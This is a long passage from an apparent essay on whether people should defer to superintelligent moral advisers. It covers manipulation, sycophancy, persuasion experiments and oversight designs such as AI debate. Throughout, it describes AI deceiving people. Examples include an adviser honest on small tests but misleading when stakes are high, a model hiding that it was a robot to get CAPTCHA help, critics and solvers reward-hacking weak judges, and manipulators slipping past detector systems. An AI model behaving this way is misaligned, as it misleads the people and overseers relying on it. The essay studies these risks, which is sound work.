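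This is a good reply to the worry about acting for the right reasons. With a million lives at stake, it would be strange for a minister to care much about her own moral credit. A superintelligence might also be an excellent ethics teacher. But Hills's point about new cases is harder to answer. Suppose parliament accepts, purely on the adviser's word, that people in later centuries count for a tenth as much as people today. If nobody understands why, officials can't tell whether the same reasoning applies to foreigners or animals. They would have to ask the adviser each time, so deference on one question would lead to deference on many.

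In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) expects people to limit their deference to machines because a machine can't bear responsibility, so people remain responsible for the decision. That may make some officials more careful. But ministers are also responsible for dams, and they still defer to engineers about whether a dam will hold.

### Could people recognise a moral expert?

McGrath also doubts that people could identify moral experts, because they have no independent way to check who is right about ethics. To test someone on hard moral questions, people would have to answer those questions themselves.

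Sliwa replies that this argument would also rule out believing what other people say they saw, which is reasonable even though nobody can check people's eyesight without relying on someone's eyesight. A person's own moral judgement lacks an independent check too, so that lack can't explain why she should prefer her own judgement to a friend's. She needs reason to think only that the friend is reliable on this question, not that he is right about everything. She might have such a reason because he has shown good judgement before, gives sensible answers to related questions, or comes recommended by someone she trusts.

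These signs work less well for an adviser far above human level. If it answers related questions sensibly, people learn that it agrees with them where they are competent to judge, but they learn much less about the questions it understands better than they do. Lackey suggests judging experts partly by how clearly they explain things and how well they listen, which people can assess even when they can't tell who is right. But a manipulative superintelligence would also explain things clearly and listen well.

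Sliwa herself doesn't think that testimony can settle controversial questions. Eleanor might come to believe that eating meat is wrong because a thoughtful friend says so, but she could just as easily have asked an equally thoughtful friend who disagrees. Such disagreement would matter less if one adviser were clearly much better at ethics than any human, but people would first have to establish that it was, which raises McGrath's problem again. Sliwa's comparison with a person's own judgement is also less reassuring here. People's moral judgement is often biased, but usually not by an agent trying to bring about a particular decision, whereas a misaligned adviser might choose its answers for that purpose.

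In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, so they must sometimes defer to a moral expert who is less likely to be mistaken. He thinks deference seems fishy partly because moral judgements usually go with emotions about particular things. Someone who judges for herself that cruelty is wrong is typically upset by the cruelty, not just by the thought that something wrong is happening.

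Enoch's argument would apply even more strongly to a superintelligence that made far fewer moral mistakes than people do. But the duty is to minimise the risk of wrongdoing, which includes the chance that the adviser is lying. Other things may not be equal either, since wrongly letting a million people die is much worse than most mistakes officials might make without the adviser.

### The cost of a little doubt

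An expert can be competent and still have bad intentions. Lackey uses this point to argue against preemption in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*. Lange adopts a definition of authority that requires the expert to be both able and "prepared" to help, but people may not know whether an adviser meets that definition.

Suppose officials think an option is equally likely to be right or wrong. They have an honest adviser that judges such options correctly 95% of the time, whether the option is right or wrong. If it recommends the option, they should be 95% confident that the option is right.

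Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the adviser would recommend this option whatever the truth, perhaps because the option would give it more power. Otherwise it is honest, as before.

- If the option is right, the chance that the adviser recommends it is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 = 0.955.
- If the option is wrong, the chance is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.145.
- So the officials' confidence should be 0.955 / (0.955 + 0.145), or about 87%.

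Their chance of being wrong has risen from 5% to 13%. Making the adviser more intelligent would help only a little. Even if it never made an honest mistake, their confidence would be 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. To get much higher, they would have to reduce the 10%.

The doubt matters far more when the option seems monstrous. Suppose the officials initially gave only a 1% chance that letting the epidemic spread was right:

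| Initial chance that the option is right | Adviser's accuracy when honest | Confidence if it is certainly honest | Confidence with a 10% doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 95% | 16% | 6% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |

The last row matters most for superintelligence. If the officials were certain that a nearly infallible adviser was honest, they should believe even its advice about the epidemic. If they had a 10% doubt about its honesty, they should be 91% confident that it would have recommended the option whether or not the advice was right. Even with a 1% doubt, they should be only 48% confident that the advice was right.

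The officials can't set aside their own moral reasons while they doubt the adviser's honesty. A defender of preemption could object to the 1% because it comes from those reasons, which the adviser has already considered. But the adviser's recommendation reflects them only if the adviser is honest.

The same doubt does not reduce officials' confidence in the advice if the adviser recommends against the option. In the original example with even odds, they could be 95% confident that the option was wrong, because an adviser determined to promote it would never have advised against it. This works only if officials know which option a dishonest adviser would favour.

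### Why a good record may not help

Officials might try to remove the doubt by testing the adviser on small questions. Suppose it answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. An adviser that ignored the truth, and so was right half the time, would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right, while an honest adviser that is right 95% of the time would have a 36% chance. The test almost rules out an adviser that misleads people on everything.

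But an adviser might mislead people only when the stakes are high. On small questions it would behave exactly like the honest one, so it would also have a 36% chance of getting all 20 right. If the officials gave this possibility a 10% chance before the test, they should still give it 10% afterwards:

0.1 × 0.36 / (0.1 × 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.36) = 0.1

A long record of correct answers on minor questions doesn't show that an adviser can be trusted on major ones. An adviser that wanted to influence major decisions would have reason to be scrupulous about minor ones, just as a con artist may repay several small loans to get a large one.

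Officials can learn more from an adviser's record if the adviser can't tell which questions matter. Suppose each test question had a 5% chance of tricking a selectively dishonest adviser into exposing itself. After 50 questions without incident, the officials' doubt would fall from 10% to just under 1%. Whether anyone could build such tests for a superintelligence is a practical question, but officials would at least need to be able to recognise a misleading answer. That is easiest on questions with checkable answers, where a dishonest adviser has the least to gain by lying. A thousand correct proofs would show that the adviser is good at mathematics, but they would be very weak evidence of its honesty about ethics, because the checker would have rejected any false ones.

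## How could AI advice manipulate people or weaken their judgement?

An adviser could mislead people without telling them anything false. Manipulation is changing someone's beliefs or choices by means that bypass or exploit their reasoning. Honest persuasion offers reasons and evidence for people to examine, and it fails if they find them weak. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves, whether or not it also leads to a bad outcome. On this view, an adviser that frightened a government into adopting an excellent policy would still have wronged it.

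Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) quotes a definition by Susser and colleagues on which manipulators influence people "intentionally and covertly", and notes that Klenk has offered counterexamples to the claim that manipulation must be covert. Guilt-tripping seems to be one, since it can work on people who know it is happening. It is also unclear whether AI systems intend anything, which makes the definition hard to apply to them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) describes a test for intent that doesn't depend on what a system feels or wants. A system has the relevant intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

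### Hard cases

Take the earlier choice between policy A, which is expensive and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 6%, and policy B, which is free and cuts it to 9%. An adviser that wanted A could push ministers towards it without saying anything untrue:

- It could select the facts, describing the catastrophe in detail and leaving out the hospitals that the government would have to close to pay for A.
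- It could frame them. Policy A "cuts the risk by 40%", but it also raises the chance of getting through the century safely from 90% to 94%. Both statements are correct, and the first sounds much more impressive.
- It could present a short list that omits B. If A appears beside two policies that cost more and work less well, it looks like the sensible choice.

Even honest advisers have to select, frame and omit information. An adviser that generates ten thousand options has to drop nearly all of them. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, say that transparency supports rational persuasion only when it is full and non-selective. No adviser could literally meet that standard. A more usable test is whether the advice would still persuade ministers if they knew how the adviser had chosen what to tell them. They wouldn't mind learning that it had left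 out options that were worse in every respect, but they would mind if it had left out an option because they would have picked it. Ministers can't easily apply this test themselves, because they see only the options they are given.

Framing is the hardest of these cases. Suppose ministers choose A when they hear "40%" and B when they hear "from 90% to 94%". There may be no fact about what they would choose if nobody influenced them, much as there may be no fact about what Mira would conclude if the order of the arguments didn't matter. An honest adviser could give both figures and let ministers notice the conflict.

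### Why an adviser might mislead people

An adviser might have aims of its own, and if it wants officials to spend money in a particular way, it has a reason to change their minds. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its rewards usually depend on what people do. The aim needn't be sinister. The adviser in Othman and Sandholm's example steered a government towards a programme that would probably fail, just to improve its own forecasting score. Gabriel and colleagues imagine a fitness assistant, trained to maximise engagement, that keeps quiet about the risks of exercising too much. They also describe a real test in which a language model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot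 and make up an excuse.

The adviser's owner may have such aims even if the adviser does not. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) uses this episode to illustrate the fear that companies could steer what millions of people believe by changing a chatbot's instructions or training. A company could make this harder to notice by favouring some sources over others. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds that suppliers could gain power even if everyone had equal access to the best models, since they could decide which positions those models will argue for.

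An AI adviser can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. Developers train models partly on people's approval, so a model can learn to tell people what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy.

### Advice that flatters

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) compared 11 models with human advice-givers and found that the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often. It also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all of them cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. The Decoder gives the example of someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home.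 GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

Three experiments with 2,405 people measured the effects of sycophantic answers. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about a point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. The experiments compared the two models with each other, so part of each gap may come from the critical model making people readier to apologise. In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model was less likely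 to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain some of the effect.

People still trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again, so developers have little commercial reason to fix the problem. Telling people whether an answer came from a human or an AI did not significantly change the answer's effect on them. People who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected, which is worrying because a superintelligence might be seen as very objective.

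The models in this study are no longer the newest, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be sycophantic. If it were, it might give a minister who mentioned that she favoured policy B an excellent case for B, and give a colleague who favoured A an equally good case for A. They could discover the problem by comparing the advice they received, but a cabinet that already agreed would have no conflicting advice to alert it.

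### How persuasive AI already is

Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a non-political chat, and how many points further AI moved it.

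| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and looked at what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not a statistically significant change.

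AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how much people were persuaded, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell how accurate a persuader was, since their sense that the persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05).

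Giving people more claims than they can check, some of them false, exploits the limits of their attention, even if no single message looks manipulative. This is another hard case for the definition of manipulation, because giving people a lot of relevant information looks like honest persuasion.

In another experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

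Among people whom the team contacted again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is only somewhat reassuring for irreversible decisions, because a cabinet could act before the effect fades.

Nobody has measured how persuasive a superintelligence would be. Writing more would help it only up to a point, because people can read only so fast. At equal length, the AI in this study was about as good as some of the best human debaters. To be much more persuasive than they were, a superintelligence would have to be much better at choosing what to say, which is plausible but still a conjecture. Officials may also be harder to persuade than the public, since AI's lead over humans was smaller, though still present, among participants who already knew more about the issue.

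### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

Those participants had sat through a conversation about one policy with somebody who was trying to change their mind. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, recruited registered voters from three American states, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks:

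- The covert group's chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening.
- The control group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The open-persuasion group used the same ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The team used answers about a payment of $1,500 a month to estimate how people would vote on it. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted the estimated vote by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a more sensitive measure based on three questions showed a small effect from covert persuasion (0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation).

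The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the rarity of the message doesn't fully explain its small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did get it was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

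These results are encouraging about elections but much less so about advice. A government that consults an adviser about long-term risk raises the subject itself and may discuss it for weeks. In an experiment closer to that situation, the same team paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed either to present social media positively or to give a balanced view. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. That is about five times the effect of eight weeks of passing remarks, although the subject was different. Nobody has tested months of slanted advice on a question that officials care about.

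### Would anyone notice?

The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it. But they trusted and used it about as much as the control group did. A superintelligence would presumably be subtler than a chatbot following a short set of instructions.

People could ask another AI to watch for manipulation. One argument for optimism is that spotting a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing it. Suppose a manipulator drafts a hundred plausible messages and sends the one it expects to move the reader furthest towards policy A. A defender that is equally good at predicting people can also predict this effect and warn the reader.

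However, a sound argument for A would also push the reader towards A. The defender sees only the message the manipulator sent, not the 99 it rejected, so it can't tell whether somebody chose the message for its effect. The defender could look for a pattern, since a balanced source that favoured A in half of its messages would send ten in a row for A only about once in a thousand times. But an honest adviser with good reason to prefer A might also send ten in a row.

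The defender therefore has to judge the arguments themselves. It can check claims about what A would cost, but it may not be able to check a subtle argument about what present people owe to later generations, because nobody knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth about such questions. A manipulator could imitate an ordinary philosophical discussion and introduce an error that neither the reader nor the defender can find. If the defender instead treated every surprising change of mind as a sign of manipulation, it would also flag people who had good reasons for changing their minds, and moral views might stop developing in directions it didn't expect.

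The argument also relies on the defender being as capable as the manipulator. If a government has one superintelligent adviser and only human officials to check it, the same reasoning suggests that the officials will fail. They would need a second system of similar ability that didn't share the first one's aims, and whether they have one depends on how people design the advice.

Simpler methods have limits too. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of steering people's decisions about public policy, finance or health, and in some conversations also told it to use manipulative techniques. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict its success. A filter that counted them could therefore miss the most effective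 messages. Velez and colleagues are more hopeful about detecting a company's interference, because covert persuasion has to show up in what a chatbot writes. Outsiders could regularly send it the same prompts and check whether the answers become more political.

### Moral advice

People may be no harder to sway about right and wrong than about basic income. In an early experiment by Krügel and colleagues, published in 2023, people tended to follow ChatGPT's advice on moral decisions and underestimated how much it had influenced them, according to a summary in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026).

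Venerina and colleagues then compared an AI's influence with pressure from a group. They gave 165 people in Russia a series of dilemmas about whether, for example, to sacrifice one life to save several. On most of the dilemmas, the participants in three of the groups heard an answer that went against accepted moral norms:

- One group heard it from six people on a video call, who were secretly working for the researchers.
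- Another heard it from what they believed was an AI. It was in fact a set of recordings in a robotic voice.
- A third heard the supposed AI add a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

A control group answered without hearing anyone else. On the study's scale, where a lower score means more conformity, people given AI answers without reasons scored 1.56, those given AI answers with reasons scored 1.23, and those given a human majority's answers scored 1.12. The difference between the AI answers with reasons and the human majority was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

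People also seem to have conformed to the AI differently than to the human majority. In the human group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from those they wrote on their own forms, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. The researchers conclude that the AI's reasons changed what people thought, whereas the human majority mostly changed what they were willing to say in public. They suggest that the AI's influence may last longer, but they did not test anyone after the session.

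Whether this counts as manipulation is debatable. The AI gave reasons, and honest persuasion also works by giving people reasons to reconsider. But the researchers had chosen the answers because they were unpopular, and the justifications were only a sentence or two long. People may have responded more to being given a reason than to how good the reason was.

A model can supply reasons for almost any conclusion, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them AI advice on eight everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, a language model argued for each option from each of the two conflicting values. Someone who cared most about family and was deciding whether to take a promotion could hear that refusing it would let them be there for their children, or that accepting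 it would pay for their children's needs. They could also hear that refusing it would keep them free for a bigger job later.

Each participant saw three advisers. One matched both the participant's reasons and the choice their values favoured, one matched only the choice, and one matched only the reasons. Participants said they would ask the adviser that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, more often than either of the others. This may be sensible, since an adviser that shares someone's values but reaches a different conclusion can show them something they have missed. It also suggests that a manipulator could easily persuade people by learning what they value and defending whatever it wants in those terms.

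People were more cautious when the AI would have more control. When Park and colleagues asked about new tasks, people chose to use no adviser in 12% of choices where the AI would only be consulted, and in 38% where it would act on their behalf. The study measured which advisers people preferred, so it doesn't show that anyone made a worse decision.

### Losing the habit of judgement

Even an honest adviser that is usually right could weaken people's judgement. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue that people develop practical wisdom by making their own decisions. Practical wisdom is Aristotle's term for the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. If machines take over those decisions, people get less practice and the ability may fade. Gabriel and colleagues similarly worry about "intellectual deskilling".

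None of the experiments above tested whether relying on AI advice makes people lose the ability to judge for themselves. Cheng and colleagues found a narrower effect, that one conversation could affect people's judgement of one conflict. A test would have to follow people for years and compare those who often asked an AI for moral advice with similar people who didn't. The loss might also matter little. Most people have got worse at mental arithmetic since they began carrying calculators, and they manage. An adviser that asked people for their own view first, or explained its reasoning well, might even improve their judgement.

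But people may need moral judgement, unlike arithmetic, to notice that their adviser has gone wrong. The officials in the earlier example, whose adviser told them to let an epidemic kill a million people, began almost sure that this was wrong, so a little doubt about the adviser's honesty was enough to keep their confidence in its advice down to 9%. Suppose their successors have deferred to an adviser all their careers and have no firm moral views of their own. If they begin 50% confident that letting the people die is right, the same advice should leave them 91% confident, even with the same doubt about the adviser's honesty. They would be reasoning correctly from their beliefs, but they would have lost the judgement that protected the earlier officials.

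### When models learn from the people they influence

If millions of people consult the same few advisers, their opinions may also grow alike. Switching adviser might not help much, because leading models' answers about moral grounds are already closer to each other than to people's. Sycophancy would tend to slow this convergence, since answers that affirm each user's views leave disagreements between users in place. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

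Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a possible feedback loop between AI models and their users. Models learn opinions from people and repeat them to users, who become more confident in them. Developers then train new models on what those users write. They hypothesise that this loop eventually leads a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change, a form of lock-in.

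In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate some unknown quantity. Each person keeps collecting evidence of their own and also hears the AI's estimate, which the AI has formed by combining everybody's views. People make one mistake, which is to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they told it. Let *λ*₁ be how far the AI trusts each person's stated confidence and *λ*₂ how far each person trusts the AI's, where 1 is full trust. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

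(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂.

If this number is below 1, the recycled confidence dies away and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. The group's earliest errors then outweigh everything it learns later, and it becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, the number passes 1 once both kinds of trust exceed 0.1 (100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1), so even people who heavily discount what the AI tells them could become locked into a false belief. But Qiu and colleagues note that trust usually falls as groups get larger, so a system with millions of users wouldn't necessarily push the number above 1. Fact-checking, and anything that models learn from sources other than people, would also work against lock-in.

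A loop like this would be particularly bad for an adviser that estimates what citizens would think after long reflection. Suppose it tells people that later generations deserve only a tenth of the weight given to people today, and many come to agree. A later version that studied these citizens would find support for the figure and might report it with more confidence, although nobody had found a new argument.

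The evidence that this is already happening is weak. Qiu and colleagues used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only combined their own views. On all four topics, the group converged on an extreme position. The simulation shows how language models behave when researchers tell them to trust an authority, and people may behave differently.

The team also measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in a year of messages from 167,062 ChatGPT users. Over time, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the trend turned downwards when new versions of the models replaced old ones, as the hypothesis predicts. When the team followed the most active individual users and controlled for other factors, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two were statistically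 significant. These measures also depend on what people write about, which can change without their beliefs changing, for instance if they start using a chatbot for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues aren't certain why the drops occurred, and suggest that AI companies could find out more with randomised experiments on their own chatbots.

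## How could advice be designed so that people can test it?

Some designs make it easier for people to notice when an AI adviser is wrong. Philosophers have mostly compared what an adviser could offer an individual, such as a ranking of options or a set of questions. Computer scientists have mostly looked for ways a weak judge could check a stronger system, for example by having a rival system argue against it.

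### One family and three designs

Suppose Ruth's father is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. He has always said he wants to stay in his own house. Ruth has a job and two teenage children. She could move him into a care home, pay carers to visit him every day, or have him live with her.

One possible adviser would apply Ruth's own values better than she can. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, base this design on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows every non-moral fact, can hold them all in mind at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer judges from no particular person's point of view, whereas the adviser would tell Ruth what she ought to do given her own principles. It would ask her what she cares about, gather the facts, and rank her options by how well they fit her values.

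Suppose it scores each option out of 10 on three things that matter to her, then averages the scores using her weights. (The numbers are invented.)

| Option | Father's wishes | His safety | Ruth's work and family | Total if she weights them 40/40/20 | Total if she weights them 20/60/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | 2 | 9 | 8 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Visiting carers | 9 | 5 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Living with Ruth | 6 | 8 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.4 |

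The adviser would recommend that Ruth's father stay at home with carers under the first set of weights, and that he go into care under the second. Ruth might well give the second set in the week after a fall and the first set a month later, and the adviser would apply either set faultlessly. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that such an adviser monitor its user's physical state and warn her when she is too upset or tired to judge well, which might help.

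This design protects Ruth's right to decide by her own standards and saves her a lot of work. She can test part of it by changing the weights and seeing whether the ranking changes. But she can't easily check the score of 9 for safety, and she can't tell from the ranking whether 60% is a sensible weight. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that users will reconsider their principles when advice seems wrong to them. That is plausible when the advice is a surprise, but if Ruth was already leaning towards the care home, she will probably just feel reassured.

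They would also have a group of moral experts build in some limits, such as never advising anyone to kill. If Ruth's father asked her to help him die, the adviser would have to say it couldn't advise on that.

Lara and Deckers, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), object that Ruth has too little to do. She doesn't need to understand how her values lead to the recommendation, so if the machine broke she would decide no better than before. Their assistant has no list of values, either its designers' or hers. Ruth proposes an answer, and the assistant questions it:

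- Does she know how often residents of this care home fall?
- By "safe", does she mean that he is less likely to fall, or that he will live longer?
- Last year she supported him when he refused an operation, because it was his life. Why doesn't that apply now?
- She has slept for four hours. Is tonight a good time to decide?

Ruth would end up with reasons that she can explain to her brother and use again when another relative falls ill. But she wouldn't be given an answer, which matters if the hospital wants to discharge her father on Friday. She would also lose some of the benefit of consulting something wiser than she is, since her conclusion can't be much better than what she can reason out with help.

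The questions aren't neutral either. Asking about the operation pushes Ruth towards leaving her father at home, while asking about a neighbour who died after a fall would push her the other way. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that stop the assistant from favouring particular values, but it would still press users to be consistent, and they themselves argue that calling consistency good is a value judgement, not a truth of logic. They also suggest giving the assistant a personality like the user's, so that the user trusts it more. I'd leave that feature out, because a manipulator could use the same method.

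Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish machines that tell people what is right from machines that inspire them to see it for themselves. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case her knowledge depends on his reliability, or he can point at the window so that she relies on her own eyes. They think the Socratic assistant is the most promising inspiring machine, so the two designs overlap. But an inspiring machine could do more than ask questions. It could tell Ruth that she wants the care home mainly for her own peace of mind, as long as she treats this as a thought to examine and not as a verdict.

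This helps anyone who doubts an adviser's honesty. Sonja and her colleague Rahij have a running joke that her statistics are wrong. One day the joke prompts her to check them again, and she finds a real mistake that Rahij knew nothing about. Ruth could similarly learn from an ignorant or insincere adviser, because she accepts only what she can confirm.

Ruth gives up everything that she can't confirm, including most of what a superintelligence would know and she wouldn't. An insincere adviser could also be selective about what it points out. Landes and colleagues mostly want people to become better motivated, and they accept that their design makes demands on users. Ruth has to take the machine seriously enough to think about what it says, but not so seriously that she just obeys. Many people who ask for advice are tired and would rather have the verdict.

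All three designs assume that the adviser acts in Ruth's interest. *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement* (Erler and Müller, 2023) points out that a company could program an adviser to nudge users towards its business partners, which in Ruth's case might be a chain of care homes. The paper suggests that every recommendation should come with a detailed justification, and that independent bodies could certify advisers much as they certify human professionals. Certification would probably catch an adviser that always recommends the same chain. It would be less likely to catch one that behaves well in ordinary cases and misleads people only when the stakes are high.

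### Setting two advisers against each other

Ruth could ask a second system to argue against the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems defend different answers, and training rewards the one a human judge picks. In one of their examples, a user asks where to go on holiday, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to find out how long a passport takes, rather than compare the two holidays.

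The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. If so, a system does best by telling the truth, because its rival will expose anything false. Irving and his co-authors tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that could see only six pixels of each image. When two debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

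Experiments with language models have had more mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Some participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, which was as likely to be false as true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

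Debate helped, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones. The debaters had no special training, and each had only three turns of up to 100 words.

AI judges benefited less from debate. When they were assigned no prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for plans to have older, trusted models supervise newer ones without human help.

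*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its experiments, a strong model attempted programming and logic problems, a critic said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated its objection as evidence in itself. The explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairings, but officials could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a rival adviser has done their checking for them. Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable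 benefit, so a single good critique may be enough.

Debate could also change what an adviser learns during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When they also rewarded the same model, acting as a critic, for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when a program rewarded correct answers directly.

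However, the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. The team had to cap critiques at 150 words, which also kept honest critics from explaining their points fully. People have a similar weakness. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's advantage over elite debaters came largely from making more claims than anybody could check.

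None of these debaters was a superintelligence. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues compared four games that test how well weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. Debate had the highest success rate, but in every game the rate fell as the gap in ability between the two systems grew.

### When no fact settles the matter

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers couldn't otherwise tell whether the judges had improved. Debate may work differently on questions about ends. Suppose one system tells Ruth her father's safety matters most, and the other says his wish to stay at home does. Neither has said anything false, so neither can prove the other wrong. The argument never narrows to something she can look up, like the passport, and she will probably side with whichever system argues better or agrees with what she already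 thought.

This is clearest if there are no moral facts. If there are, one of the two systems may be wrong, but it could still be as hard to refute as the other. Nobody knows whether the true side has an advantage in moral debates, and measuring this would require already knowing which side is right.

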